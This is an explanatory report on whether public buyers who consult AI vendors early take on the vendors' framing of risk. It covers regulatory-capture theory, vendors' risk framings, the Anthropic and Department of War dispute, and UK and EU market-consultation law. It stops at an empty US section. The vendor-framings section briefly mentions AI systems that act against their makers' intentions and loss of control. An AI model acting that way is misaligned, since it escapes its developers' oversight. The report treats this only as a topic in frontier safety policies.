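# Does early engagement with AI vendors lead buyers to adopt the vendors' framing of risk?

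## What counts as early engagement, and what would adopting a vendor's framing of risk look like?

Early engagement is contact between a public body and interested companies before that body publishes a draft of its decision. The decision may be a tender (the document in which a public buyer sets out what it wants and invites bids), a policy or a binding rule. For AI, these companies are mostly vendors, firms that sell or want to sell AI systems. Procurement law usually calls them suppliers. Officials have reason to talk to vendors because vendors know how their systems work, what they cost and where they fail, while an official who has never bought or regulated such a system may know none of this.

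The worry is that officials pick up a vendor's judgments about risk along with the facts. A vendor who explains a product also explains what can go wrong with it, how much that matters and whose job it is to prevent it. Officials who write that account into a tender or a rule may have learned something true, but they may also have adopted a view that benefits the vendor. The two look much alike from outside, which is the main difficulty in studying the subject.

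### From first idea to contract or rule

A purchase often begins with a problem inside an office, such as a city call centre that cannot keep up with its calls. The earliest contact with vendors tends to be informal. A vendor may ask for a private meeting, or present its products and plans to officials in a supplier briefing. In a demonstration, the vendor shows the system at work, often on questions it has chosen. Once the buyer has a budget and a rough plan, it may hold an industry day, where it describes the planned purchase to many vendors at once and takes their questions. It may also issue a request for information, a set of written questions that any company can answer, without committing the buyer to a purchase. Some vendors offer a free pilot, a trial in the buyer's offices that can run for months.

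When a public buyer does this to prepare a purchase, it is called market consultation ("preliminary market engagement" in UK law), and procurement law sets limits on it. The buyer then drafts its requirements, publishes the tender, compares the bids and signs a contract. Early engagement ends when the buyer publishes its first draft.

Early engagement does not follow a fixed order. A free pilot may start before anyone has thought of a tender, in which case the buyer writes its requirements while its staff are already using one vendor's product. Pilots and private meetings give a single company a long time to make its case without competitors present. By contrast, an industry day brings rivals together, and a request for information leaves a written record.

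Rules follow a similar path. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the American procedure, in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The agency prepares its draft in the pre-proposal stage. Agencies also issue requests for information at this stage, some of which lead to guidance or a white paper and never to a rule. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) lists what an agency's staff may face over the life of one rule: letters, telephone calls, meetings, follow-up memoranda, formal comments, and, after publication, petitions for reconsideration and notices of appeal. Only the contacts before the proposal count as early engagement. Formal comments go onto a public docket, but an earlier telephone call may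 leave no record.

### One chatbot, two framings

A framing of risk is a choice about which harms count, how to measure them, who is responsible for them, and what would fix them. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024), a review of 68 journal articles, describes framing as highlighting some elements of reality and leaving out others. Everyone who tries to make sense of an issue does this, so the word "framing" need not imply bad faith. Framing becomes strategic when the aim is to persuade others of a particular view.

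Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking permits, housing benefit and rubbish collection. The chatbot will sometimes be wrong. In an early meeting, the vendor presents wrong answers as a user training problem, saying people need to learn how to ask and when to double-check. The city could instead treat them as a problem of liability and appeal.

| Part of the framing | Wrong answers as a matter of training | Wrong answers as a matter of liability and appeal |
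|---|---|---|
| Harms | Residents ask badly, or trust an answer too readily, and end up confused | A resident follows a wrong answer and misses a deadline or loses a benefit |
| Measures | Average accuracy, user satisfaction, share of conversations that end without a call to staff | Wrong answers on questions with legal or financial consequences, number of residents who acted on them, time until correction |
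| Responsibility | The resident, who should check; the city, which should teach people to use the tool | The city, which put the chatbot in front of residents; the vendor, as far as the contract makes it pay |
| Remedy | Tutorials, a warning under each answer, the next version | A saved record of the conversation, a person to turn to, an appeal in which the resident can rely on what the chatbot said |

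The middle column contains no false claims. People who know that chatbots make mistakes may well check more often, and training may be the cheapest way to prevent some of the harm. But two cities that agree on the error rate would still write different tenders if they framed the risk differently, with one asking for training materials and the other for conversation logs and an indemnity. The choice of measures probably has the most influence and gets the least notice. If a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the resident leaves satisfied without calling staff, the exchange counts as a success on two of the three measures in the middle column.

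The liability framing appears in a rule that New York City proposed on 20 October 2026 for businesses that use automated customer service. Companies would have to disclose the chatbot, offer customers a person instead, and avoid responding with irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). When the chatbot cannot do what the customer asks, the handover to a person would have to be quick (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). All of these duties fall on the business that deploys the chatbot. The proposal covers private companies, so it does not show how the city would write a tender for its own chatbot.

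### Three kinds of capture

Scholars have long used the term "regulatory capture" for officials coming round to an industry's view. It means the steering of public decisions away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation much as they would buy any other product, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Politicians supply it because firms with a lot at stake can offer money and organised support, while ordinary voters have little reason to follow the details. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing it.

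Wagner, a law professor who studied American pollution rules, defined information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of processing it, to gain control over a rule. It doesn't require buying anyone off. The law obliges an agency to consider everything it receives, so a well-funded party can overwhelm the staff with technical detail until groups with less money drop out. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist or the dominant party isn't trying to manipulate anyone. A city buying software has no such duty, so applying the idea to a purchase means broadening it somewhat, to cover influence through the volume, complexity or selection of the information officials rely on. One example would be a vendor that provides thick reports on average accuracy and nothing on complaints.

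Cultural capture is the subtlest of the three. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses the term for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings of the world, carried by identity, status and relationships. Kwak, a legal scholar, opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that classification left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. A framing of risk can likewise determine who is answerable to whom. Kwak does not call the case proof of capture, however. The regulator may have just read the statute that way, and one can argue that sparing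 banks fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper.

### Why agreement does not establish capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) state that caution more fully in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They require anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the move. It is not enough to show that the industry had a motive or benefited. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard. They accept that their bar may cause some real cases to go unrecognised, but they think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

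Stigler's own evidence shows why they are so strict. He found that American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, and took this as a sign of railway influence, because trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese relay Carpenter's alternative explanation, that states with long hauls may just have been less densely populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads. Legislatures that cared only about safety could therefore have set the same limits. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter gives other reasons why a decision might match an industry's wishes, including ordinary representation and a real overlap between the industry's interest and the public's. Tran and colleagues repeat the warning for rules on AI.

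People still make accusations of capture freely. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against new AI-specific laws partly because the largest technology companies are likely to shape them. He cites Stigler, whose data came from trucking and occupational licences. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that those who lose a policy fight apply the capture label differently from those who win. An accusation of capture from a disappointed party is therefore weak evidence by itself.

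### Telling adoption from learning

A buyer or regulator adopts a vendor's framing when contact with the vendor leads it to accept that framing without independent grounds. Adoption is a weaker claim than capture because it doesn't require that the vendor intended this or that the public lost by it. Three tests bear on whether contact caused the buyer or regulator to accept the framing and whether it lacked independent grounds.

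A buyer can adopt a vendor's framing only if the vendor held it first. If the city's own memos treated wrong answers as a training problem before anyone met the vendor, the city did not get that framing from the vendor. Checking the order takes dated documents from both sides. Even if the vendor did hold the framing first, that proves little, because both may have drawn on a common source such as a technical standard or a consultant's report.

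A buyer who shares a vendor's framing might have reached it anyway. For example, a city that has trained its staff on every earlier piece of software may think of training without a vendor suggesting it. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, notes that whether people see capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the nearest substitute is a similar buyer who did not talk to vendors.

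A buyer has learned from a vendor, rather than merely adopted its framing, if independent evidence supports that framing. Suppose a trial by researchers with no tie to the vendor finds that short training halves the number of residents who act on wrong answers. Then the city has learned something, even if it first heard the idea from a salesperson and would never have thought of it alone. This test is needed because the same conversation can lead to both learning and adoption. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which one kind of industry activity shifts an official's preferences and also produces useful information, and the prospect of winning the official over can give the industry a reason to supply more of it.

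An independent trial can measure whether training works, but it cannot settle who should bear the loss when training fails. For that part of the framing, the buyer needs another basis, such as its legal duties to residents. Carpenter suggests something similar for regulators in an essay published on ProMarket, using the intent of the statute as a workable stand-in for the public interest. He also warns that universities, which increasingly depend on corporate and government money, are not perfectly independent judges either.

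### What an ideal study would compare

In a hypothetical experiment, sixty cities plan to buy a chatbot for residents. Before any contact with vendors, each city's team writes down how it would deal with wrong answers, covering harms, measures, responsibility and remedy. Researchers then randomly assign the cities to four groups. One group meets a vendor that treats wrong answers as a training matter, and another meets a vendor that treats them as a contract matter. A third hears the same technical facts from an engineer with nothing to sell, and the fourth gets no briefing until its tenders are published. Readers who don't know which city had which meeting then score the tenders and, later, the signed contracts.

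The most telling comparison is between the two groups of cities that met vendors, because both heard the same facts. If each group's tenders move towards the framing of the company it met, the cities have adopted a framing along with the information. If every briefed group instead moves the same way and the unbriefed cities don't change, learning is the better explanation. Dodge and Metze distinguish studies that count frames, tracking how prominent they are and how long they last, from studies that interpret what they mean. Scoring the tenders would require both approaches, since the word "training" could appear in every tender and mean a remedy in one and an excuse in another.

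No published study appears to have run this comparison on buyers of AI. Kwak doubts that psychology-style experiments are practical in regulatory policy, and few cities would let officials' contact with vendors be assigned at random. The existing evidence comes from looser comparisons, in which officials who seek out vendors may have agreed with them from the start. Its strength depends on whether anyone recorded the officials' views before the contact, whether similar officials had no contact, whether those who changed their minds moved towards the views of the particular company they had met, and whether anyone checked the new views against independent evidence. Similar wording in a tender and a vendor's brochure does not establish any of these things.

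## How do AI vendors describe risk, and do they agree with one another?

Researchers can trace a buyer's framing of risk to a particular vendor only if vendors describe risk differently. If they all give the same account, the buyer's tender won't show which meeting the framing came from. Vendors set out their views most fully when they write for lawmakers, large customers and the press, while the AI FactSheets they fill in for public buyers each cover a single product.

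### Four framings

Vendors often describe risk as customers misusing a sound product. They do this mainly through usage policies, which list things the customer promises not to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company shut down "CCP-sponsored cyberattacks that attempted to abuse Claude", meaning attacks backed by the Chinese Communist Party. "Abuse" puts the fault on the user, which is fair for state hackers but is little help when a resident asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer.

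Vendors also commonly frame risk as a technical matter that testing can settle. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, describes tests that give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model has crossed a threshold, meaning that they should raise few false alarms and miss few real dangers. Anthropic's 2025 policy calls its test results "strong evidence" of a model's skill. Yew and Judge (2025) quote both documents in *Anti-Regulatory AI* and distrust the use companies make of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that scores on safety benchmarks do not indicate how a model will perform once people use it. This matters to a city even if it trusts the vendor completely, because a chatbot can pass every test its maker ran and still get housing benefit wrong if none of those tests covered it.

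The largest developers also describe risk as catastrophe from the most advanced models. Their policies usually take the form of if-then commitments, in which the company adds matching safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain capability. Anthropic's policy has four "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The capabilities concern chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act against their makers' intentions. Such policies have spread well beyond a few Californian firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. In a January 2026 essay that the California court quotes, Amodei also warned of a political catastrophe, "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and asked for "bright red lines".

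Critics object that this framing crowds out more ordinary harms. According to *AI Safety* (2024), the April 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, and by December 2023 the emphasis had moved towards the safety of the AI itself. The timing fits the complaint, but ChatGPT was released between those dates, and lawmakers could have changed their wording in response to the technology without being influenced by vendors.

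Finally, industry bodies describe government action as the risk. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, an American technology trade association, calls a court ruling on federal purchasing "troubling" and points to the uncertainty it creates for contractors. Legislation is a more common target. Google told the EU in 2021 that open-source software should fall outside the AI Act because such software was "critically important to AI innovation", and in 2024 the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, sought open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, a Californian safety bill.

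Each framing fills in the four parts (harms, measures, responsibility and remedy) differently.

| Framing | Harms | Measures | Responsibility | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Cyberattacks, forbidden uses | Violations that the vendor detects | The customer who breaks the terms | Usage policies, monitoring, closing accounts |
| A matter for testing | A model that crosses a threshold or fails a test | Test scores | The people who design and run the tests | More and better tests |
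| Catastrophe | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, tyranny | Dangerous capabilities in the newest models | A few leading developers and their governments | Safeguards that grow with capability |
| Regulation as the risk | Slower innovation, lost competitiveness | Cost and delay of compliance | Lawmakers and regulators | Fewer, later or more uniform rules |

A resident who misses a deadline because a city chatbot gave the wrong date does not fit well in any row. Nobody misused anything, the model may have passed its tests, and no one would call the result a catastrophe. Under the framing in the last row, a law giving the resident a right of appeal would be part of the problem.

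### How often the framings appear in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to count the ways AI companies try to influence regulation. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy (lobbying, private meetings), conflicting involvement (such as officials who take industry jobs), market influence, elusion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Two researchers separately read the same 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, along with the supporting passage.

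The team counted 249 instances, most often of influence on debate and elusion of law, which includes both ignoring laws and reading them in contentious ways. In 49 of the articles, the team also found arguments that companies and officials used to justify this conduct. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came third, and competitiveness came fourth with 12. These arguments all fit the framing of regulation as the risk.

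The numbers depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Twenty-five came from a pool shared among researchers, which deliberately included stories about regulation and the shaping of narratives. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the UK, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appears in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the red-tape argument appears in 28% and 11%. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage, but they reflect only what one news agency chose to report.

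The articles were also hard to judge. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. They settled their differences through discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable procedure for a first attempt, but the final counts reflect the shared judgment of a team that regards capture as an emergency.

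A larger limit is that the list counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whatever the lobbyist wants and whether or not it works, so a company that lobbied for stricter rules would qualify. The entry closest to adoption is "Government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry positions or consider no others. It appeared most often alongside the competitiveness argument, in eight articles. In a news report, a minister who had cared about competitiveness for twenty years would look the same as one who had taken the argument from industry. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and interpretive, and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. It also doesn't measure whether the companies persuaded any official.

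Some officials clearly need no persuading to relax AI safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers worldwide that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. In June 2025, when the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the same administration had swung to something close to panic over advanced models. If officials can change their minds that fast, a study of their contacts with vendors has to date their views precisely, or it will attribute to vendors changes that events caused.

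### Can safety work hold back the law?

Yew and Judge argue that companies use the testing framing to serve the framing of regulation as the risk. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how programmers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished two ways of reducing a law's burden, which are avoiding the law and changing it, mostly by lobbying. Yew and Judge find technical versions of both in AI. Encryption, for example, gives users more privacy, but it can also serve avoidance, because a company that cannot read its users' messages has nothing to hand over to regulators and so faces fewer demands.

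Yew and Judge describe change as a loop that depends on testing. In their account, companies present their tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary commitments based on those tests seem sufficient. Companies also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives lawmakers a reason to wait and governments a reason to fund more research. That research gives the tests more authority, which makes the voluntary commitments look better still. OpenAI called the science nascent in a 2023 response to a request for comment. Amodei wrote in 2024, about SB 1047, that the science's nascency "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge add that government institutes can end up reassuring the public about this arrangement, and they cite reporting that the British institute often keeps its results private.

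A test can be both the best available and immature, so the companies may be right on both counts. *Beyond Benchmarks* agrees that the science is weak, but it concludes that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks, while the companies conclude that regulators should hold off. The main question is who carries the risk while the science matures, and test results can't settle it.

Yew and Judge argue that safety work can affect the law, whatever its motive. They are careful not to say that the tools fail or that the companies are insincere. Their claim is hard to refute, because almost any voluntary measure, even one that works, could weaken the case for a compulsory one.

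Some vendors have asked for binding rules, which suggests that they aren't only trying to avoid regulation. Anthropic is the clearest case. A federal appeals court has referred to "the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". In his February statement, Amodei complained that the law "has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

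The reply weakens the claim that the industry is united behind deregulation. It is less effective against Yew and Judge, because Anthropic also wrote the 2024 letter. Asking for regulation in general is easy, so a company's response to a particular bill that would bind it is a better test. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that the federal government had let industry expertise lead on AI testing, and that large parts of the industry then fought hard against SB 1047, though the bill required only documentation and review from the largest companies. Accepting a heavy loss to keep a limit in place would be a stronger sign of sincerity, and one vendor did so in 2026, although the limit was in a contract.

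### When the vendor wanted tighter limits than the buyer

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department cleared the company for top-secret work while the limits were in force.

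In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei described as "reserved for US adversaries, never before applied to an American company".

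The two sides were describing different risks. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person involved. A buyer could check that claim about performance, and Anthropic offered to research it with the department, which did not accept. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rested more on values. Under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Testing can't settle whether AI should be used that way. In an email that January, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", which was only partly true.

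The department considered Anthropic itself the risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations, pointed to the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and doubted that the software would keep working if Anthropic disliked an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no backdoor into deployed systems, and recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court in Washington was less reassured. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

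Those two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September the appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a separate exclusion, which is still in force. That exclusion rests on a 2018 law on supply chain security, which defines the risk more broadly and requires no bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, writing that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a 13 October request for the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that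 the court would probably agree, given its record in three earlier cases.

The department worked closely with Anthropic for about two years and then rejected its framing outright, so contact does not always lead a buyer to adopt a vendor's framing, even when the buyer trusts the vendor with secrets. This case is limited evidence about other buyers, though. The department is among the most powerful customers in the world, and Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. A city IT office has no such options and would more likely accept the vendor's terms or go without. The dispute was also openly political. Hegseth's January memorandum had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", so he had probably made up his mind before the February meeting.

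According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at that meeting but said the department had many other vendors "that have never raised" them. If that is right, an ordinary buyer who had met only those other vendors would have heard nothing about either risk. Early engagement can also shape a tender through what vendors don't mention, which would be very hard to trace afterwards.

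### Where vendors agree and where they part

Vendors agree most about which harms to discuss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched technical reports and model documentation from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on a dozen or so kinds of harm. The documents covered seven model series, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Both American and Chinese developers discussed discrimination and hate speech, violent or illegal content, malicious use, and factual errors. They said much less about addiction and deskilling (losing abilities by handing tasks over to an AI). A keyword search finds mentions of a harm but doesn't measure the work done on it, so the gap in effort could be wider or narrower. University research has a similar gap. In 2025, about 10 of 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences dealt with threats to cognition and mental health.

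Some of the agreement among vendors may have come from governments. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on discrimination and illegal content partly because the law already covers these harms, though they admit that their reasons rest largely on their own perception. A regulator that finds a vendor's list of harms familiar and sensible may therefore be seeing the effect of its own earlier rules. Companies also have a commercial reason to focus on these harms, since customers notice an offensive answer at once but may never notice that they have stopped thinking for themselves.

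Vendors also largely frame misuse and testing the same way. The biggest developers commonly talk about catastrophe, and the companies that have published frameworks make similar if-then commitments, but they disagree over whether those commitments should become law. Open-source developers and trade associations have pressed for exemptions or lighter rules. Anthropic has asked for more regulation than most, though it had reservations when a bill got specific. Vendors disagree most sharply over whether a vendor should limit what a government may lawfully do with its product, and people within the same company disagree about this too. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. CCIA and three other trade associations also backed Anthropic, but CCIA's later complaint about uncertainty for contractors doesn't show that its members want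 the same two limits as Anthropic.

A buyer can find out where vendors disagree by meeting several of them, and a researcher could check whether tenders lean towards one company's view on those points. Neither method works where vendors agree, because a sixth vendor would list much the same risks as the first five. Someone with nothing to sell has to raise missed deadlines, lost skills and the right of appeal.

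## What may buyers and vendors discuss before a tender, and what do buyers gain?

Public buyers in the UK, the European Union and the United States may talk to vendors before they publish a tender. The rules in all three are mainly meant to keep competition between bidders fair. A company that helps prepare a purchase may learn things its rivals don't know, or steer the requirements towards its own product, and the rules are meant to stop it from winning the contract that way.

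### What UK buyers may ask

The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) has governed most public purchasing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since February 2025. Scotland's devolved bodies follow separate rules. Section 16 of the Act, headed *Preliminary market engagement*, lets a public buyer engage with "suppliers and other persons" before it publishes a tender notice, for six purposes:

- developing its requirements and its approach to the purchase
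- designing the procedure, the conditions for taking part or the criteria for scoring bids
- preparing the tender notice and the documents that go with it
- identifying suppliers that may be able to do the work
- identifying likely contract terms
- building suppliers' capacity to deliver the contract

Buyers and vendors can discuss every part of how risk is framed under this list. A city that wants a chatbot may ask vendors which wrong answers its requirements should rule out, how its scoring should measure accuracy, and who should pay under the contract when a wrong answer causes a resident to lose a benefit. It may also ask whether a warning under each answer would be enough.

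The list is deliberately broad. The UK government's *Guidance on Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024) explains that the government wants buyers to feel confident about talking to the market, and that the purpose of a contact decides whether section 16 applies, however informal the contact is. An official who asks a vendor over coffee what accuracy target would be realistic for a coming tender is carrying out preliminary market engagement. A general supplier briefing may fall outside the section. So may a free pilot that began before anyone planned a purchase, although the vendor may teach staff more during a pilot than in any meeting.

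Buyers who use this freedom must take steps to ensure that suppliers who took part gain no unfair advantage and that nothing else distorts competition. Parliament did not specify the steps. The UK government suggests sharing relevant information with all suppliers and giving them enough time to bid. It also tells buyers not to tailor a purchase to one supplier.

A buyer must exclude a supplier if it considers that the supplier has an unfair advantage that cannot be avoided. This applies to both competitive tenders and direct awards, which are contracts given without a competition. For example, a vendor that ran a six-month pilot for a city may have seen thousands of residents' real questions. The city could remove the names, give the questions to every bidder and allow a few extra weeks to study them. If privacy law prevented that and nothing else would remove the advantage, the city would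 have to exclude the vendor. The city itself judges whether the advantage is unfair and whether it can be avoided, and it may be reluctant to lose the one bidder it already knows. A rival could challenge a decision to let the vendor bid, but only if it had heard about the pilot.

Section 17 of the Procurement Act 2023 requires a buyer that has carried out preliminary market engagement to publish a notice of it before the tender notice, or to explain in the tender notice why it did not. The buyer may publish the engagement notice after the meetings. The UK government expects buyers to publish one as standard practice, and gives national security and the imminent failure of a critical service as examples of good reasons not to. Anyone who doubts a buyer's reasons can complain to the buyer or to the Procurement Review Unit, which oversees how public bodies apply the Act. This advice dates from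 April 2024, and the change log on the Cabinet Office's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance documents* page, which runs to March 2026, lists no changes to it except added links.

The notice shows that a conversation took place, but it may reveal little of what anyone said. Buyers must describe the format of an event but need not state its purpose. The government advises them to record what they told suppliers and what they heard, and calls it best practice to put the results in the tender documents where appropriate, but neither section requires this. A researcher trying to find out whether a city had thought of training before it met a vendor might therefore find the date of the meeting but not the slides shown there.

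The duties in sections 16 and 17 don't apply to contracts below the Act's value thresholds, which may include a small chatbot subscription. They also don't apply when buyers purchase through a framework, an agreement under which suppliers have already won the right to sell on set terms. These purchases need no tender notice, and talks beforehand don't count as preliminary market engagement, although general duties such as acting with integrity still apply.

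Several buyers may also consult the market together, with one publishing a notice for all of them. This saves everyone time, especially small vendors, who can't send staff to a dozen separate events. It also means that a dozen tenders can draw on the same event's account of what goes wrong with chatbots.

### The EU directive and the *Fabricom* judgment

The UK provisions derive from European ones. Article 40 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, allows buyers to consult the market to prepare a purchase and to tell companies about their plans. Buyers may take advice from independent experts, public authorities or companies, and may use it as long as this doesn't distort competition or breach the principles of non-discrimination and transparency. Independent experts are most likely to raise what vendors leave out, but they are only an example in the article, so a buyer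 that consults only vendors also complies.

Article 41 covers a company that has advised the buyer and then wants to bid. The buyer must give the other bidders the relevant information that came out of the advice, and must set adequate time limits. It may exclude the company only if there is no other way to treat bidders equally, and it must first let the company show that its involvement cannot distort competition. The buyer documents these measures in its report on the procedure. Unlike section 17, the directive does not require the buyer to publish a notice about the consultation. The UK government calls the section 17 duty a key difference from the 2015 regulations, which implemented the directive in UK law.

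The right to be heard before exclusion goes back to *Fabricom*, a March 2005 judgment of the European Court of Justice (joined cases C-21/03 and C-34/03). Belgium had barred anyone who had carried out research, experiments, studies or development for a public contract from bidding for it. Fabricom, a contractor, challenged the ban. The Court agreed that a company that prepares a contract may know more than its rivals and may shape the conditions in its own favour, even without meaning to. But it rejected the ban because Belgium gave such companies no chance to prove that their experience could not distort competition in the particular case.

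Carpenter and Moss require proof that an industry acted with intent before they call its influence capture. The Court saw a problem even without such proof, and the unintended influence it described is close to what happens when a buyer adopts a vendor's framing. However, the Court was concerned with harm to other bidders, and the remedies address that harm by giving rivals the same information and more time, or by removing the adviser. Even when the adviser is removed, the conditions it suggested can stay in the tender.

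### The Public Procurement Act proposed in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the 2014 directive and its two companions and apply directly in every member state. The Commission's press release, reproduced on the Norwegian site Europalov in *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), says the proposal "encourages better market consultation". A draft of the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes market consultation as "a standard preparatory tool, with safeguards to prevent distortion of competition". The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that the adopted proposal also encourages consultation as a standard tool. The safeguards in the draft thus have the same purpose as those in the 2014 directive.

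The draft would also have required public buyers to publish a plan of their needs at the start of each budget period. This would have given researchers a dated statement from the buyer, possibly from before its first meeting with a vendor, which would have helped them tell whether the buyer had learned from vendors or adopted their framing. Neither the press release nor the summary by Loyens & Loeff mentions this plan, so the requirement may have been dropped.

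A new innovation procedure, for buyers who want something the market doesn't yet offer, would change early engagement more. The buyer would set out a societal challenge instead of a fixed specification, go through market consultation, selection, testing, validation and assessment, then buy the result directly from one or more successful participants. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* adds that one procedure can cover both the research and the finished product, and that the companies would generally keep the intellectual property.

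Under this procedure, a city might announce that residents wait too long for answers about housing benefit. Some companies would propose a chatbot, while others might suggest clearer forms or a call-back service. Describing the problem openly keeps the city from fixing on one product too early. It also leaves the companies to design more of the solution and to do much of the thinking about what could go wrong with it. The testing stage could correct this, because the city would see each system at work before paying for it, but the tests will reveal only the failures that somebody decided to measure. The procedure also ends without a new tender, where an outsider might have asked about other failures.

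One part of the proposal would give buyers a framing of risk that didn't come from a vendor. It would require them to consider security and public safety from the first planning stages, including cyberattacks, espionage, foreign interference and overreliance on suppliers from outside the EU. Lawmakers can evidently require every buyer to consider a list of harms, but this list reflects governments' worries in a tense period and would do little for a resident who acted on an AI system's wrong answer.

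The Council's early discussions of the proposal have focused on value thresholds and preference for European suppliers, according to *Negotiation watch*, a tracker run by the procurement consultancy Corvers. Market consultation therefore doesn't seem to be among the first disputes. The EU institutions aim to finish in the last quarter of 2027, and Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks adoption before late 2027 is unlikely. The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force, so Articles 40 and 41 will probably remain the law until at least late 2029.

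### Biased ground rules in the United States

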